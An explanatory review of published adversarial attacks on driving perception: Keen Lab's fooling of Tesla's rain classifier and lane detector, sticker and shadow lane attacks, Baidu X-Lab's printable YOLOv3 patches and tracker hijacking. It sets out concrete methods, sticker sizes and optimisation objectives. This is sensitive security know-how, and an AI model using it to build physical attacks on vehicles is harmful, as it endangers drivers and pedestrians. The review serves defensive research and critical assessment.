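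Keen Lab's researchers knew the picture's dimensions but not how many bits Tesla used for each pixel, so they first calculated the total size for every possibility from 1 to 32 bits. Then they watched the data that the vision program copied to the graphics chip. Only one of the 32 sizes appeared, 2,457,600 bytes, which meant 16 bits per pixel.

A file in the firmware described the network's structure and gave the size of the lane output as 640 by 416 values. The researchers checked all 77 places where the program reserved memory on the graphics chip and found a block of the right size. To learn when the result was ready, they saved the contents of that block after each of 75 candidate calculations and displayed them as pictures, one of which showed the lanes.

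Keen could now replace the camera's image with its own picture and read the network's output, but it still could not easily calculate which changes to a picture would cause an error. Tesla had converted the network's arithmetic to 8-bit integers for speed and compiled some layers in a private form, so Keen treated the network as a black box despite having root access to the computer that ran it. Each test also had to run on the car and took at least a second, so 10,000 tests would take almost three hours. But Tesla had shipped the same network to its customers, so a picture or road marking that caused an error in Keen's tests might also cause one in a car that nobody had hacked.

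## Keen Lab's 2019 attacks on Tesla's wiper and lane perception

Keen began with the windscreen wipers, which relied on a neural network but on little else in Autopilot. This let the researchers learn to fool a network in the car before dealing with maps and steering. They then turned to lane detection, where a mistake could send the car into oncoming traffic.

### How the car detected rain

Traditional automatic wipers use an optical sensor that measures light reflected from the windscreen. Raindrops reduce the reflection, and the wipers start when it falls below a certain level. Tesla used a camera and a neural network instead, beginning with software update 2017.50.3.

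Tencent Keen Security Lab explained in its 2019 report that Tesla's wiper system used a picture from a fisheye camera with a 120-degree view. A separate network, the rain classifier, took the picture and scored the likelihood of water on the windscreen from 0 to 1. Another part of the software compared the score with a threshold, took account of the driver's sensitivity setting and chose a wiper speed.

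Keen treated the classifier as a black box, as it did the lane network, feeding in its own images and reading the scores. It gave 0.25 as an example of a score high enough to count as a success.

### Searching without gradients

Attackers normally follow the gradient, which measures how the score changes when each pixel changes slightly. Without the network's weights, they have to estimate it one pixel at a time, by making the pixel slightly brighter, then slightly darker, and comparing the two scores. The camera's picture had 1,280 × 960 pixels, or about 1.23 million, so a full gradient would take about 2.46 million tests. At one second per test, a single gradient would take 28 days, and an attack normally needs many.

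Keen tried several published black-box methods, including Zeroth Order Optimization, which estimates gradients from scores alone, and a substitute attack, in which the attacker trains a second network to imitate the target and then uses it for a transfer attack. Both needed too many tests.

Keen then chose particle swarm optimisation, which needs only the scores. The algorithm starts with a group of random guesses, called particles, and moves each one towards the best results so far. Jing and colleagues, who later used the same algorithm on lane detection, give the update rule for a particle's velocity. With the step that applies it, the rule reads:

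v(t+1) = w·v(t) + c₁r₁·[p − x(t)] + c₂r₂·[g − x(t)]

x(t+1) = x(t) + v(t+1)

The particle's current position is x, which for the wipers was a pattern of noise to add to the picture, and v is the change to x in each round. The particle's best position so far is p, and the best position of any particle so far is g. The constant w controls how strongly the particle keeps its old direction, while c₁ and c₂ control how strongly it moves toward p and g. The random numbers r₁ and r₂ keep the particles from all moving in the same way.

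For example, the noise at one pixel in one particle might be 200, after rising by 50 in the last round. At that pixel, the particle's own best pattern has 300 and the swarm's best has 500. If w is 0.3, c₁ and c₂ are 1 and both random numbers are 0.5, the next change is 15 + 50 + 150 = 215, which raises the noise to 415. The algorithm updates every pixel this way, then tests the new pattern on the car.

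Keen used a swarm of 50 noise patterns, so each round took at least 50 seconds. Each pattern was the size of the full picture, with every noise value below 1,000 on a 16-bit scale. After "several" rounds, one picture's score rose from 0.0113 to 0.8204, although the original and altered versions looked almost the same to a person. When Keen fed the altered picture to the car, the wipers started working very fast.

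This digital attack had little practical use, because an attacker with enough access to insert the picture could have sent the wipers a command directly. But it showed that Keen could fool a commercial network without using its gradients and with relatively few tests.

### From a picture file to a television

A physical attacker cannot set every pixel that the camera records, so Keen first confined the noise to a patch. The score fell but stayed above the threshold. But the researchers could not reproduce the patch accurately outside the computer, because its shape and brightness were hard to control. They also tried to reduce the number of points they had to change, again with disappointing results.

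Keen Lab thought fooling the rain classifier was harder than fooling a network that recognises road signs. An attacker can concentrate on the sign, but raindrops may appear anywhere on the windscreen, so the rain classifier has to use the whole image, and a patch covers only part of it.

To solve the problem, the researchers tested each picture on the car itself. They showed it on a television, let the fisheye camera record it through the windscreen, and used the classifier's score to produce the next picture. Each test already included any distortion from the screen, glass or lens, so they didn't have to predict it. They called this "end to end adversarial example generation".

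They still had to choose a type of picture. Salt-and-pepper noise, a scatter of black and white dots, barely raised the score, whether in grey or in colour. Keen suspected the camera's resolution was too low to capture the dots. Worley noise, which graphics programmers use to imitate stone, water or living cells, worked much better. It is made by scattering points at random and shading each pixel according to its distance from the nearest points, which produces larger shapes that a camera can capture from a distance. When the television showed this texture, the wipers reacted as if someone had sprinkled water on the windscreen.

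Keen suggested that the classifier was mainly responding to texture. If so, the attack worked partly because the picture resembled drops of water, rather than because of a pattern meaningless to people. Electrek's *Hackers show how Tesla Autopilot can be tricked* described the pictures as images of water. The classifier was still wrong, since the windscreen was dry and a driver would have seen a television, but its error is easier to understand than mistaking a panda for a gibbon.

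Keen did not report how many times it tried the television attack, how often it worked, or how far the screen was from the car. It suggested that an attacker could put a display beside the road or in the rear window of a taxi, where Chinese taxis often show advertisements, but reported no test of either. It also did not report trying to keep the wipers off during rain, which would be more dangerous than starting them on a dry day.

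### Trying to hide a lane

A lane attack had to get through more software than a wiper attack. The large shared network produced a "lane image" showing where it had detected lane lines. Other code cleaned up the edges, traced the lines across a virtual grid, gave each line control points like those of a curve in a drawing program, and removed likely false detections. The car added the remaining lines to the map it built as it drove, along with the road's shoulders and a history of recent lanes.

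Keen did not reverse-engineer the controller, which used this map to plan the car's path. Keen reasoned that the controller had no direct access to the cameras, so anyone who could change what the network detected could also change the car's path. Later research on other driving systems has shown that changing what the network detects does not always change the path.

Keen's first goal was to stop the car from detecting a real lane line. The researchers ruled out covering the line or blinding the camera, since both would obviously work and so would be uninformative. To locate a detected line in the camera's picture, they added 48 blank rows to the top of the lane image and 16 to the bottom, then doubled its size so that it matched the picture's dimensions. They could then change only the pixels on and around the line instead of searching the whole road.

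Strong noise on the left lane line removed it from the network's output, but weaker noise had almost no effect. Keen also found a pattern of patches around the line that hid it from the network in the digital image. When the researchers put similar patches on a real road, the car's central display showed only the right lane line.

However, these patches were conspicuous, and no smaller change had worked. Even with root access, a test car and several search algorithms, Keen could not discreetly hide a lane line from the system. It concluded that Tesla's lane recognition was robust and that an attacker would struggle to disable it in a moving car without alerting the driver. The researchers suspected that Tesla had trained the network on many broken or partly covered lines. The system's robustness is one of the report's more useful findings, though it received much less attention than the attack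 that followed.

### Creating a false lane

Keen then tried to make the network detect a lane line where there was none, since a network that recognised badly damaged lines might also detect a line from a few small marks. The researchers painted three tiny squares onto a camera image, and the network detected a lane with high confidence.

For the physical version of the attack, Keen Lab put small stickers on the ground diagonally across an intersection, where the normal lane lines stop. With Autosteer on, the car treated the stickers as a continuation of the line on its right and followed them. By the middle of the intersection, it had taken the line dividing the two directions of traffic as its right-hand boundary, so it drove into the oncoming lane.

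Some news coverage merged the two experiments. The Register wrote that Keen had placed three small squares on the ground, and InsideEVs' *Hackers Cause Tesla Model S To Steer Itself Into Oncoming Lane* reported three stickers on the road. In Keen's report, the three squares existed only in the digital picture. The report does not state how many stickers the researchers used at the intersection.

It also doesn't give the car's speed, the number of times Keen drove the route or how often the car took the wrong lane. The demonstration shows that the stickers could cause the error on the tested software, but not that they did so reliably.

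Neither the television attack nor the sticker attack required hacking the target car, as Keen stressed, but root access was important in developing both. It let the researchers read the exact rain score or lane image after each test, whereas an ordinary owner would see only whether the wipers moved or a line appeared on the display. Other Teslas ran the same network, but Keen did not report trying its pictures or stickers on a second car.

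### A flaw in perception or in planning?

MIT Technology Review called the stickers an "adversarial attack", which is accurate in a broad sense because Keen placed them to mislead the car. But the panda picture used a pattern that no person would read as a gibbon, while a row of marks across a road looks somewhat like a worn lane line. Keen also did not report using an algorithm to choose where the stickers went, and a person could have misled the car in much the same way by painting marks by hand.

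Keen put much of the blame on what the car did after detecting the line. It concluded that Tesla's steering decision at the intersection depended only on lane recognition by camera. It argued that a car on an ordinary two-way road needs to recognise the oncoming lane and ignore any line leading into it. A human driver might also notice the stickers, but would probably not follow them towards oncoming traffic.

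The evidence points to flaws in both the network and the controller. The network classified such small marks as a lane line with high confidence, and the controller had no effective check on the result. Better training could make the network's error rarer, but it might also make the network worse at recognising worn lane lines. A check on the car's direction would help even when the network was wrong.

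### Tesla's response

Tesla did not regard either camera attack as a realistic threat. In a reply included in Tencent Keen Security Lab's announcement, Tesla said that a television directly in front of the windscreen was "not a real-world situation that drivers would face" and raised no safety or security issue. It added that the automatic wiper setting was still in beta and that drivers could always control the wipers by hand.

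That is a fair reply to the experiment Keen performed. Unwanted wiping is mostly a nuisance, and Keen had not shown that the attack worked from a taxi or the roadside.

Tesla gave a similar answer about the stickers. It said that Keen had altered the car's surroundings, and that drivers could "easily override Autopilot at any time" with the steering wheel or brakes and should be ready to do so. Tesla also ruled out a payment from its bug bounty, which rewards people who report flaws, but in the statement that InsideEVs quoted, it acknowledged the "extraordinary amount of time, effort, and skill" behind the report. Elon Musk publicly praised Keen's work as a whole on 1 April 2019, but did not address whether the attacks on perception were realistic.

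The argument about the driver is weaker for steering than for wipers. Someone who wants to cause a crash can alter a road, and putting down stickers is easier than hacking a car. Whether the driver could prevent the crash depends on how soon they notice the swerve and how quickly the car turns. Keen's report contains no measurements of either, so it could not settle the disagreement.

### The 2021 study

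Two years later, Jing and colleagues from Keen, Hong Kong Polytechnic University and Pennsylvania State University published a more systematic version of the lane attack at USENIX Security, a leading academic conference. They assumed that the attacker owned a car with the same lane detector as the victim's but did not know beforehand how it worked.

Keen Lab's researchers wanted marks that the car would detect clearly and a driver would hardly notice. They described each set of marks with eight numbers instead of changing pixels freely: length, width, distance ahead, distance to the side, spacing, brightness, angle and the number of marks. This reduced the search from more than a million pixels to a few values, and a person could cut out the resulting marks and stick them to the road.

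To test a mark digitally, the researchers had to work out where it would appear in the camera's picture. They used the standard pinhole-camera equations:

u = Fₓ·X/Z + cₓ and v = c_y − F_y·Y/Z

X, Y and Z are a point's sideways, vertical and forward distances from the camera. Its position in the picture is given by u and v. The F values come from calibrating the camera, and the c values mark the picture's centre. Dividing by Z makes distant objects appear smaller and closer together. The researchers also corrected for lens distortion.

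They then gave each mark a score:

S(x) = V_lane(x) / V_perturb(x)

V_lane is the total strength of the false line in the car's lane image, and V_perturb is the total extra brightness of the pixels in the mark. A high score therefore means a small, faint mark produced a strong false line.

The researchers compared five search algorithms, and particle swarm optimisation found the highest scores. In one test it reached 449.70 after 87 runs of the lane detector. A simpler method, which adjusted width, length and distance one at a time, reached only 369.09 after 1,262 runs. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference in speed, because the simpler method tried every centimetre across ranges of up to ten metres, and larger steps would have saved many runs. But the simpler method could also miss combinations that worked well together, because it settled each measurement before moving on.

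The algorithm found successful marks in all five camera pictures the team tried, including ones of a dim underground garage and a dirty corner. The best marks were 1 to 5 centimetres wide, 59 to 133 centimetres long, and only 7 to 28 units brighter than the ground on a 0–255 scale. Clean ground gave the highest scores because it had less clutter to obscure a faint line.

The researchers could not control brightness as precisely on a real road, so they used white stickers. One version was a single strip 1 centimetre wide and 1.5 metres long, and another was two 40-centimetre strips with a 70-centimetre gap between them. As the car approached from 15 metres to 3 metres, its lane image showed a false line in both bright and dark conditions. Strips pointing straight ahead worked better than angled ones.

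White stickers are easier to see than the faint digital marks. The paper describes the stickers as hard to notice, but the team did not test this on drivers.

Finally, the researchers put marks at a crossroads and let the car drive through on Autosteer at an average of more than 40 km/h. With nobody touching the controls, it followed the false line into the oncoming lane and ended up 5.1 metres to the side, more than two and a half times its own width. The paper describes one drive frame by frame but doesn't give the number of attempts or the success rate for this test. It provides much better evidence than the 2019 report that small marks fooled the detector, but only a little more evidence of how often they would cause a crash.

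Jing and colleagues also answered Tesla's point about the driver. They calculated that the car would move 5.1 metres sideways in 0.918 seconds, less than the 1.20 to 1.35 seconds that people typically need to react to something unexpected. The 0.918-second figure is almost certainly too low, because a car that starts out driving straight would have to accelerate sideways at about 12 metres per second squared, which is more than ordinary tyres can usually deliver. The calculation fits a car already travelling at 30 degrees to the road.

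The real swerve must have taken longer, giving the driver more time than the paper suggests. But a collision could happen well before the car had moved the full 5.1 metres, and a driver who trusts Autosteer may not be watching closely. The researchers did not measure whether an attentive driver could have stopped the car from crossing the line.

Tesla confirmed to the researchers that the attack could change the car's behaviour, repeated that drivers must pay full attention and mentioned no plan to fix the problem. It had responded to Keen's 2016 browser attack by sending out a repair within ten days. Jing and colleagues suggested remedies including rejecting lines that are unusually thin or turn too sharply, and training the network on examples of the attack. They also recommended using GPS and radar to check whether the car was entering the oncoming lane.

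### The "Dirty Road" attack

At the same conference, a team led from the University of California, Irvine, presented an independent attack on lane centring. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen et al., 2020) criticised Keen's 2019 demonstration for fooling the car where there were no lane lines, although lane-centring systems are designed for roads that have them, and for not generating its stickers systematically.

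The Irvine team attacked openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that owners can install in many ordinary cars. Because the code was public, this was a white-box attack. They designed a large printed patch to look like a dirty road repair and kept the original lane lines visible where the patch covered them.

Their main difficulty was that Openpilot limits how far the steering can turn at each step, so fooling the network in a single camera frame at 72 km/h moves the car sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres. The patch had to keep working for many frames, even as the car's swerve changed the camera's view. The researchers therefore simulated the car's movement after each frame, redrew the road from its new position and adjusted the patch to bend the planned path further.

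They tested 80 scenarios based on recorded drives. The attack succeeded if the patch pushed the car out of its lane within 2.5 seconds, which they took as an average driver's reaction time. It did so in at least 97.5 per cent of the scenarios, taking about 0.9 seconds on average.

The team also tried a plain white line as a stronger version of Keen's approach. On roads with existing lane lines, the best line within a 12-metre area succeeded in 2.5 per cent of scenarios, compared with 66 per cent for the dirty patch. Within 36 metres, the line succeeded in 54 per cent and the patch in all of them. Keen's stickers had covered less than 5 metres. These results suggest that a few small stickers are much less dangerous on a normally marked road, but they do not contradict Keen's result, which came from a different driving system and an intersection without lines.

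In tests with a Toyota Camry, the car hit cardboard boxes next to its lane in all ten attempts, and its automatic emergency braking never activated. Sato and colleagues inserted the false lane data directly into openpilot's software, using a recording from a simulator, rather than placing a patch on the road. They tested printed patches separately, on a model road at one-twelfth scale. They acknowledged that they had not performed the complete attack on a full-size road. They also could not tell whether the patch would work on Tesla's closed software.

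### Attacks on newer driving systems

More recent studies show that networks for reading roads can still be fooled, but that fooling them often does not give an attacker control of the whole car. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) tested three open-source driving programs in the CARLA simulator. They placed adversarial patches in the scene and left the programs themselves unchanged.

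Patches designed to stop the car worked on all three programs, but steering attacks were much harder. Two of the programs, TCP and NEAT, predicted a false path when the patch was in view, but the car did not follow it. Both compare the planned direction with the next GPS point on the route and override the plan if the difference is too large. When the researchers switched off this rule in TCP, the patch pushed the car out of its lane. NEAT still resisted the attack, probably because of the controller that turns its planned path into steering commands.

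This supports Keen's view that planning was part of Tesla's problem in 2019. It also shows that Keen was too quick to assume that changing the network's output would change a car's path. The comparison is limited, however, because Wong and colleagues knew of no deployed vehicle that used these programs, and they switched off realistic lighting on the patches. Ordinary GPS can be off by several metres, so on a real road it might not reliably distinguish a car's lane from the oncoming one.

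*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) gives a similar warning. It cites earlier work in which attacks made a detector miss more than 70 per cent of objects without affecting the complete driving system, and it argues for tests on real hardware that include the car's reactions.

Other researchers have caused failures on real cars. The 2026 revision of *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) describes an attack that uses sunlight instead of stickers. An attacker puts up a canopy with long holes on private land beside a road, and sunlight passing through the holes forms bright stripes in the canopy's shadow. Lane detectors can mistake these stripes for painted lines.

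In simulations with openpilot, the stripes caused violations in up to 100 per cent of runs in two of three scenarios. In a real-world test, a car with a Comma 3X, a device that runs openpilot, left its lane and hit a barrier. In a separate study that simulated driving conditions, 83.6 per cent of participants did not notice the pattern. Unlike Jing and colleagues' method, this one doesn't require reverse engineering the victim's car, but it needs sunshine and a suitable piece of land. Tracking lines over time, instead of judging each frame separately, stopped the detectors from accepting 58.5 to 68 per cent of the false lanes.

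Many driving systems now also combine several cameras to map road edges, lane dividers and crossings as the car moves, rather than only looking for lane lines in a single forward view. Lou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving*, found that two such models tended to map the left and right edges of a road as mirror images. Even without an attack, one model missed the asymmetry in 31 of 100 scenes such as forks and merges, and the other in 60.

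The researchers exploited this with a torch or a patch at the roadside. By partly blinding a camera, they could make a turning look like a straight road. In tests on recorded driving data, the attacks made up to 44 per cent of the targeted routes unreachable and sent up to 27 per cent of planned paths across a real road boundary. The team also produced false maps on a test vehicle in five real locations. Extra training on asymmetric roads reduced the problem. *TwinIR* (2026) aims to produce the same two effects with near-infrared lights, which people cannot see.

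None of these studies tested Tesla's current software, and Keen tested a version from 2018. Researchers often use openpilot and CARLA because anyone can inspect the code and run thousands of tests.

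## Baidu X-Lab's attacks on object detection and tracking

Baidu's X-Lab also studied computer vision for driving, but it attacked a model that anyone could download rather than a car on sale. On 6 December 2018, at the Black Hat Europe conference, its researchers showed how a printed patch could make an object detector report an object that wasn't there or miss one that was. An object detector finds the cars, people and signs in a picture, draws a rectangle called a bounding box around each, and labels it.

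### How YOLOv3 finds objects

Zhong, Jia and colleagues, in *Perception Deception*, chose a popular detector called YOLOv3, short for "You Only Look Once". It has 147 layers and about 62 million weights. It takes a picture of 416 by 416 pixels and divides it into three grids, with 13, 26 and 52 cells along each side. Every cell proposes three boxes, each based on a standard shape called an anchor. The total is therefore:

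3 × (13² + 26² + 52²) = 3 × 3,549 = 10,647

Each of these 10,647 candidates comes with 85 numbers. Four give its position and size, one gives the likelihood that it contains any object, and 80 give the confidence for each type of object the model knows, such as "car" or "stop sign". The horizontal position and the width, for example, come from these formulas:

x = σ(tₓ) + cₓ and w = p·exp(t_w)

Here cₓ is the cell's column, p is the anchor's width, and tₓ and t_w are outputs of the network. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, which keeps the box's centre inside its cell. In the coarsest grid each cell is 32 pixels wide, so a box centred in the middle of column 11 is at 11.5 × 32 = 368 pixels. If the anchor is 116 pixels wide and t_w is 0.1, the box is about 128 pixels wide. A small change in the network's outputs can move or stretch a box as well as change its label.

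Nearly all the candidate boxes are useless. The program throws out those with low confidence scores, and when several boxes overlap on one object it keeps the one with the highest score, a step called non-maximum suppression. An attacker who wants to hide a stop sign has to suppress every box that might mark it, while a single false box that survives is enough to make the program detect a sign that isn't there.

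### Building a patch that survives printing

X-Lab first tried three standard attacks that change pixels anywhere in an image file. These could fool YOLOv3, but they altered the sky and the trees, which an attacker can't do in the real world. Zhong and Jia (2018) explained in the abstract of *Perception Deception* that they therefore changed the object in front of the camera instead of the video stream. All the changes had to fit on a patch.

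They had YOLOv3's weights, so they could calculate how each pixel of the patch affected the detector's output. Before each calculation, their program resized the patch, tilted it to match the scene and pasted it into the picture. They wrote these steps as differentiable functions, which means that a gradient can pass back through them from the detector to the patch. Combining the terms they described gives an objective of this general form, where P is the patch and a and b set the importance of the last two terms:

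L(P) = L_attack(T(P)) + a·NPS(P) + b·TV(P)

The program changes P step by step to make L smaller. The attack loss, L_attack, depends on the goal. For "object vanishing", it falls as the detector's confidence for the chosen type of object decreases anywhere in the picture. For "object fabrication", it falls as the detector's confidence for a false object increases. The researchers described a naive version of fabrication, which pushes more boxes towards a chosen label, and a precise version, which creates the false object at a particular place.

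NPS, the non-printability score, deals with colour. Printers cannot reproduce every colour on a screen, and cameras distort colours further. X-Lab illustrated the problem by printing a palette of 32 by 21 colours on an office printer and photographing it with an iPhone X. The score, which Mahmood Sharif and colleagues had devised for fooling face recognition, is:

NPS(P) = Σ over pixels c of [ Π over printable colours q of |c − q| ]

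For each pixel, the program measures the distance between the pixel's colour and each printable colour, then multiplies the distances. If the pixel matches a printable colour, one distance is zero, so the product is also zero. A pixel whose colour is far from all the printable ones adds a large penalty.

TV stands for total variation, which measures how abruptly neighbouring pixels differ. Its usual form is:

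TV(P) = Σ √[(P(i+1, j) − P(i, j))² + (P(i, j+1) − P(i, j))²]

A black pixel next to a white one adds much more to this sum than a gradual change of shade. Smoothness matters because a distant camera loses fine detail. Keen suspected this when salt-and-pepper noise on a television failed to start a Tesla's wipers.

T is a random transformation that slightly changes the patch's perspective in each round, so that the final design will still work if someone sticks it on slightly crooked or the camera views it from another angle. Zhong and colleagues presented this, together with total variation, as an alternative to "expectation over transformation", an established method that averages the attack loss over a chosen range of views. The difference seems small, since using a new random view in each round also effectively averages over many views.

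### What the demonstration left out

The attack's objective function had no term for changing light. X-Lab handled glare and dimness by trying to "get a stable environment", which an attacker on a public road can't do. The attack was also white-box, meaning it required access to the model's internals. The researchers concluded only that physical attacks were achievable "with careful setup".

The researchers ended with a demonstration and gave no success rates, so it is hard to say how robust the patch was. The demonstration's setting is also unclear, because a later paper by some of the same researchers describes the 2018 work as "indoor experiments" in one place and "real-world car testing" in another.

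The slides began with a disclaimer that the talk "doesn't target any commercial autonomous driving systems" and would not comment on weaknesses in existing ones. This may have been a natural precaution, since Baidu had its own driving platform, Apollo. Keen's lane-sticker attack, published the following March, is much better evidence about a car that people could buy. X-Lab explained its method more fully, though, and other researchers could repeat it without a Tesla.

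### Why a car remembers what it saw

A driving system usually acts on a series of pictures rather than a single one, because it needs to know where nearby objects are going. It links the boxes from successive frames into tracks, a process called multiple object tracking. An attack on it first appeared in May 2019, in the preprint *Fooling Detection Alone Is Not Enough* by Jia, Lu and colleagues, who published the final version in 2020 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The team included researchers from X-Lab and several American universities.

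The tracker they attacked repeats three steps for every frame:

1. It predicts where each tracked object should now be, using the object's last position and velocity.
2. It matches the new boxes to the predictions, according to how much they overlap.
3. It corrects each track's position and velocity using the box it has matched.

The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union, or IoU, the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Identical boxes score 1 and boxes that don't overlap score 0. The tracker makes its predictions and corrections with a Kalman filter, which combines its forecast with the new measurement and gives more weight to whichever has the lower estimated uncertainty.

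Detectors make mistakes, so the tracker also waits before acting on a change. It starts a track only after detecting an object for H frames in a row, and deletes one only after the object has been missing for R frames. At 30 frames per second, the recommended values were H = 6 and R = 60, so a false object must appear for a fifth of a second before it gets a track, and a tracked object must disappear for two seconds before its track is deleted.

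Jia and colleagues concluded that an attack that only hides an object would need to work on more than 98 per cent of frames, since 59 successes out of 60 is 98.3 per cent. This understates the difficulty. If each frame were an independent trial, an attack with that success rate would succeed on 60 frames in a row only about 36 per cent of the time, and it would need a rate of about 99.8 per cent to do so nine times in ten.

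However, the 60-frame rule protects only objects that the car is already tracking. If a patch works from the moment an object comes into view, it can keep the car from starting to track the object just by preventing six detections in a row, which is much easier. This may rarely work against a car in front, because the tracker will often have started following that car before the patch is close enough to have an effect.

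### Hijacking a track

Jia and colleagues developed tracker hijacking, an attack that exploits the tracker's memory. It erases the real box around an object and creates a similar box slightly to one side. The tracker matches the false box to the existing track and registers the object as starting to move sideways. By the time the attack stops, the track may have drifted too far for the tracker to match it with the real object.

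A small example shows the arithmetic. Suppose the car ahead has a box 100 pixels wide, centred at 200, and isn't moving sideways in the picture. The filter corrects its track like this:

new position = predicted position + 0.75 × error

new velocity = old velocity + 0.5 × error

The error is the detected position minus the predicted one. The filter in the paper's appendix converges to the factors 0.75 and 0.5 if time is counted in frames and its noise setting is 1, which is within the normal range. Suppose also that the tracker accepts a match when the IoU is at least 0.3.

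| Frame | Detector reports | Predicted centre | Track after the frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Real car at 200 | 200 | At 200, not moving sideways |
| 1, attacked | False box at 240 | 200 | At 230, moving 20 pixels a frame |
| 2, attacked | No box | 250 | At 250, moving 20 pixels a frame |
| 3 | Real car at 200 | 270 | No match; at 270, moving 20 pixels a frame |

In frame 1, the false box overlaps the prediction by 60 pixels out of a combined width of 140, an IoU of 0.43, so the tracker matches it to the track. The 40-pixel error moves the track by 30 pixels and gives it a false velocity of 20 pixels per frame. In frame 2, the attacker hides the car, and the track keeps drifting. By frame 3, the real box and the prediction share only 30 pixels out of 170, an IoU of 0.18, and the tracker treats them as different objects.

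Attacking one frame would not have been enough here. If the real box had come back in frame 2, its IoU with the prediction would have been 0.33, so the tracker would have matched it and begun to correct the mistake.

After a successful attack, the hijacked track can last for up to 60 frames, while the tracker takes six frames to start a new track for the real car. Jia and colleagues described two uses. In a "move-in" attack, a parked car seems to pull into the road, and the victim's car may brake hard for no reason. In a "move-out" attack, the car in front seems to leave the lane, and the victim's car may hit it. However, the tracker loses the real car for only 0.2 seconds after the attack, during which a vehicle at 72 km/h travels four metres.

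The researchers' algorithm positions the false box by moving it in the desired direction until another step would break the match with the track. The box must also overlap the patch, because a patch most strongly affects nearby parts of a picture. The algorithm then adjusts the patch to minimise L₁ + λL₂. The L₁ term is meant to erase the real box. L₂ penalises errors in the false box's position, size, confidence and label, and λ sets the weight of L₂. After the first frame, the attacker can set λ to zero and only hide the object, as in the example.

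### Near 100 per cent of what?

The team tested the attack on videos from Berkeley Deep Drive, a public collection of driving footage. They sampled 100 clips at random and then picked 20 by hand, ten for each type of attack. On average, the attack needed two to three frames. With three frames, it succeeded nearly 100 per cent of the time. X-Lab's 2018 method of hiding the object succeeded at most about 25 per cent of the time, unless it hid the object for all R frames. At two of the filter's noise settings, a single frame was enough 50 and 30 per cent of the time.

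Move-in attacks generally needed fewer frames. A parked car already seems to move away from the path of an approaching vehicle, so a false movement towards the road creates a larger change in velocity.

These results came from recorded video, without a printed patch or a moving car. An attack counted as a success if, once it had stopped, the real object's box no longer matched any existing track, whether or not a car would have crashed. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023), Wang, Luo and colleagues similarly criticized researchers for testing physical attacks that hide objects on the AI component but not on the complete driving system.

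Ma, Wang and colleagues raised a more basic problem in 2023, writing in *Towards the Practicality of the Adversarial Attack on Object Tracking* that the ICLR paper had never evaluated its method for generating patches. In October 2025, Ma, Wang and colleagues reported in *ControlLoc* that the ICLR team had specified the false boxes by hand instead of producing them by fooling the detector. When they tried the patch method from the ICLR paper's appendix, it succeeded 20.69 per cent of the time on video files and never in physical tests.

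Ma and colleagues were promoting a replacement, so they had a reason to stress the older method's failures. But Qi Alfred Chen of the University of California, Irvine, co-wrote both the ICLR paper and *ControlLoc*, which makes the criticism more credible. The criticism also fits the wording of the ICLR paper, in which Jia and colleagues gave the near-100 per cent rate for cases where an adversarial example had already fooled the detector in three consecutive frames. Their result is good evidence of a weakness in the tracker, but poor evidence that a patch could exploit it.

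The patch method failed because its two aims conflicted. If the attacker gave little weight to creating the false box, the object went undetected. With a large weight, the real box stayed in place or several boxes appeared. *ControlLoc* works on one aim at a time, first adjusting the confidence scores until only the false box remains and then improving that box's position and shape.

The attack also needs a screen, since a printed sticker can't move a bounding box in one frame and hide it in the next. The researchers put a 32-inch monitor on the back of a car and played an advertisement containing one frame that shifted the box and three that hid the car. They filmed it from an approaching vehicle and ran the videos through Apollo's detector and tracker. Over 72 combinations of angle, light and background, with five videos of each, the attack succeeded 79 per cent of the time on average.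 It worked best in cloudy weather, succeeding 87 per cent of the time.

Ma and colleagues estimated the effect on driving by feeding the false movements they had measured into Apollo in a simulator. About 72 per cent of the move-out attacks caused a collision. The rate of needless emergency stops is 96.3 per cent in the paper's abstract but 82.9 per cent in its results section. Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, could often correct the error if Apollo used it as the main sensor, but 76.8 per cent of attacks still worked when the camera was the main sensor.

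### Confusing a tracker by walking

*Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (Wang, Man and colleagues, December 2025) presents AdvTraj, an attack on trackers that works without fooling the detector. Trackers give each object an identity number, and in AdvTraj a person or vehicle moves in a way that passes its number to a nearby target. The tracker's predictions are based on steady movement between frames, so an attacker who speeds up or slows down close to the target can make the prediction for their own track land on the target instead.

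A surveillance system might then follow the wrong person. A car might combine one pedestrian's past movements with another's position and wrongly predict that somebody is about to step into the road.

In the CARLA simulator, the attack always worked against SORT, a simple tracker whose algorithm the attacker knew. The same movements fooled five newer trackers up to 93 per cent of the time. These movements require precise control, so the researchers also designed two simpler manoeuvres that a person could walk or drive. The simpler manoeuvres succeeded up to 45 per cent of the time in real-world tests.

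AdvTraj confirms the ICLR paper's main argument, that the tracker's matching step is a weakness in its own right. But AdvTraj has a different goal from X-Lab's patch and requires the attacker to be near the target and in view of the camera, so it doesn't make the patch any more practical.

### AdvBox and the "stealth T-shirt"

X-Lab also released AdvBox, a free collection of programs for attacking and defending models, first published in 2018. *Advbox* (Goodman, Hao and colleagues, 2020) lists six attacks, including the one-step method that made a model classify a panda as a gibbon, and PGD, which repeats such a step many times. The toolbox works with models built in PyTorch, TensorFlow, Keras, MxNet, Caffe2 and Baidu's own PaddlePaddle. A related project, Perceptron, measures how well a model copes with attacks and with ordinary problems such as blur, rotation and bad weather.

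The six defences in AdvBox include adversarial training and feature squeezing, which removes unnecessary detail from an input. Weilin Xu, one of the presenters at Black Hat Europe, had helped develop feature squeezing as a doctoral student. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had already broken another of the six, thermometer encoding, in 2018, so a defence's inclusion in AdvBox did not guarantee that it worked.

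Similar toolboxes, such as CleverHans and Foolbox, already existed. Goodman and colleagues said that theirs stood out because it supported attacks on cloud services and included realistic demonstrations. The most striking demonstration was the "stealth T-shirt", shown at DEF CON China in 2019, which had a pattern that hid its wearer from an open-source person detector. In the published screenshots, a piece of paper replaces part of the shirt, and the detector misses whichever of two men is behind the paper. The researchers said that their pattern was smaller than earlier ones and still worked when the fabric folded or turned, but they supported this with pictures instead of success rates.

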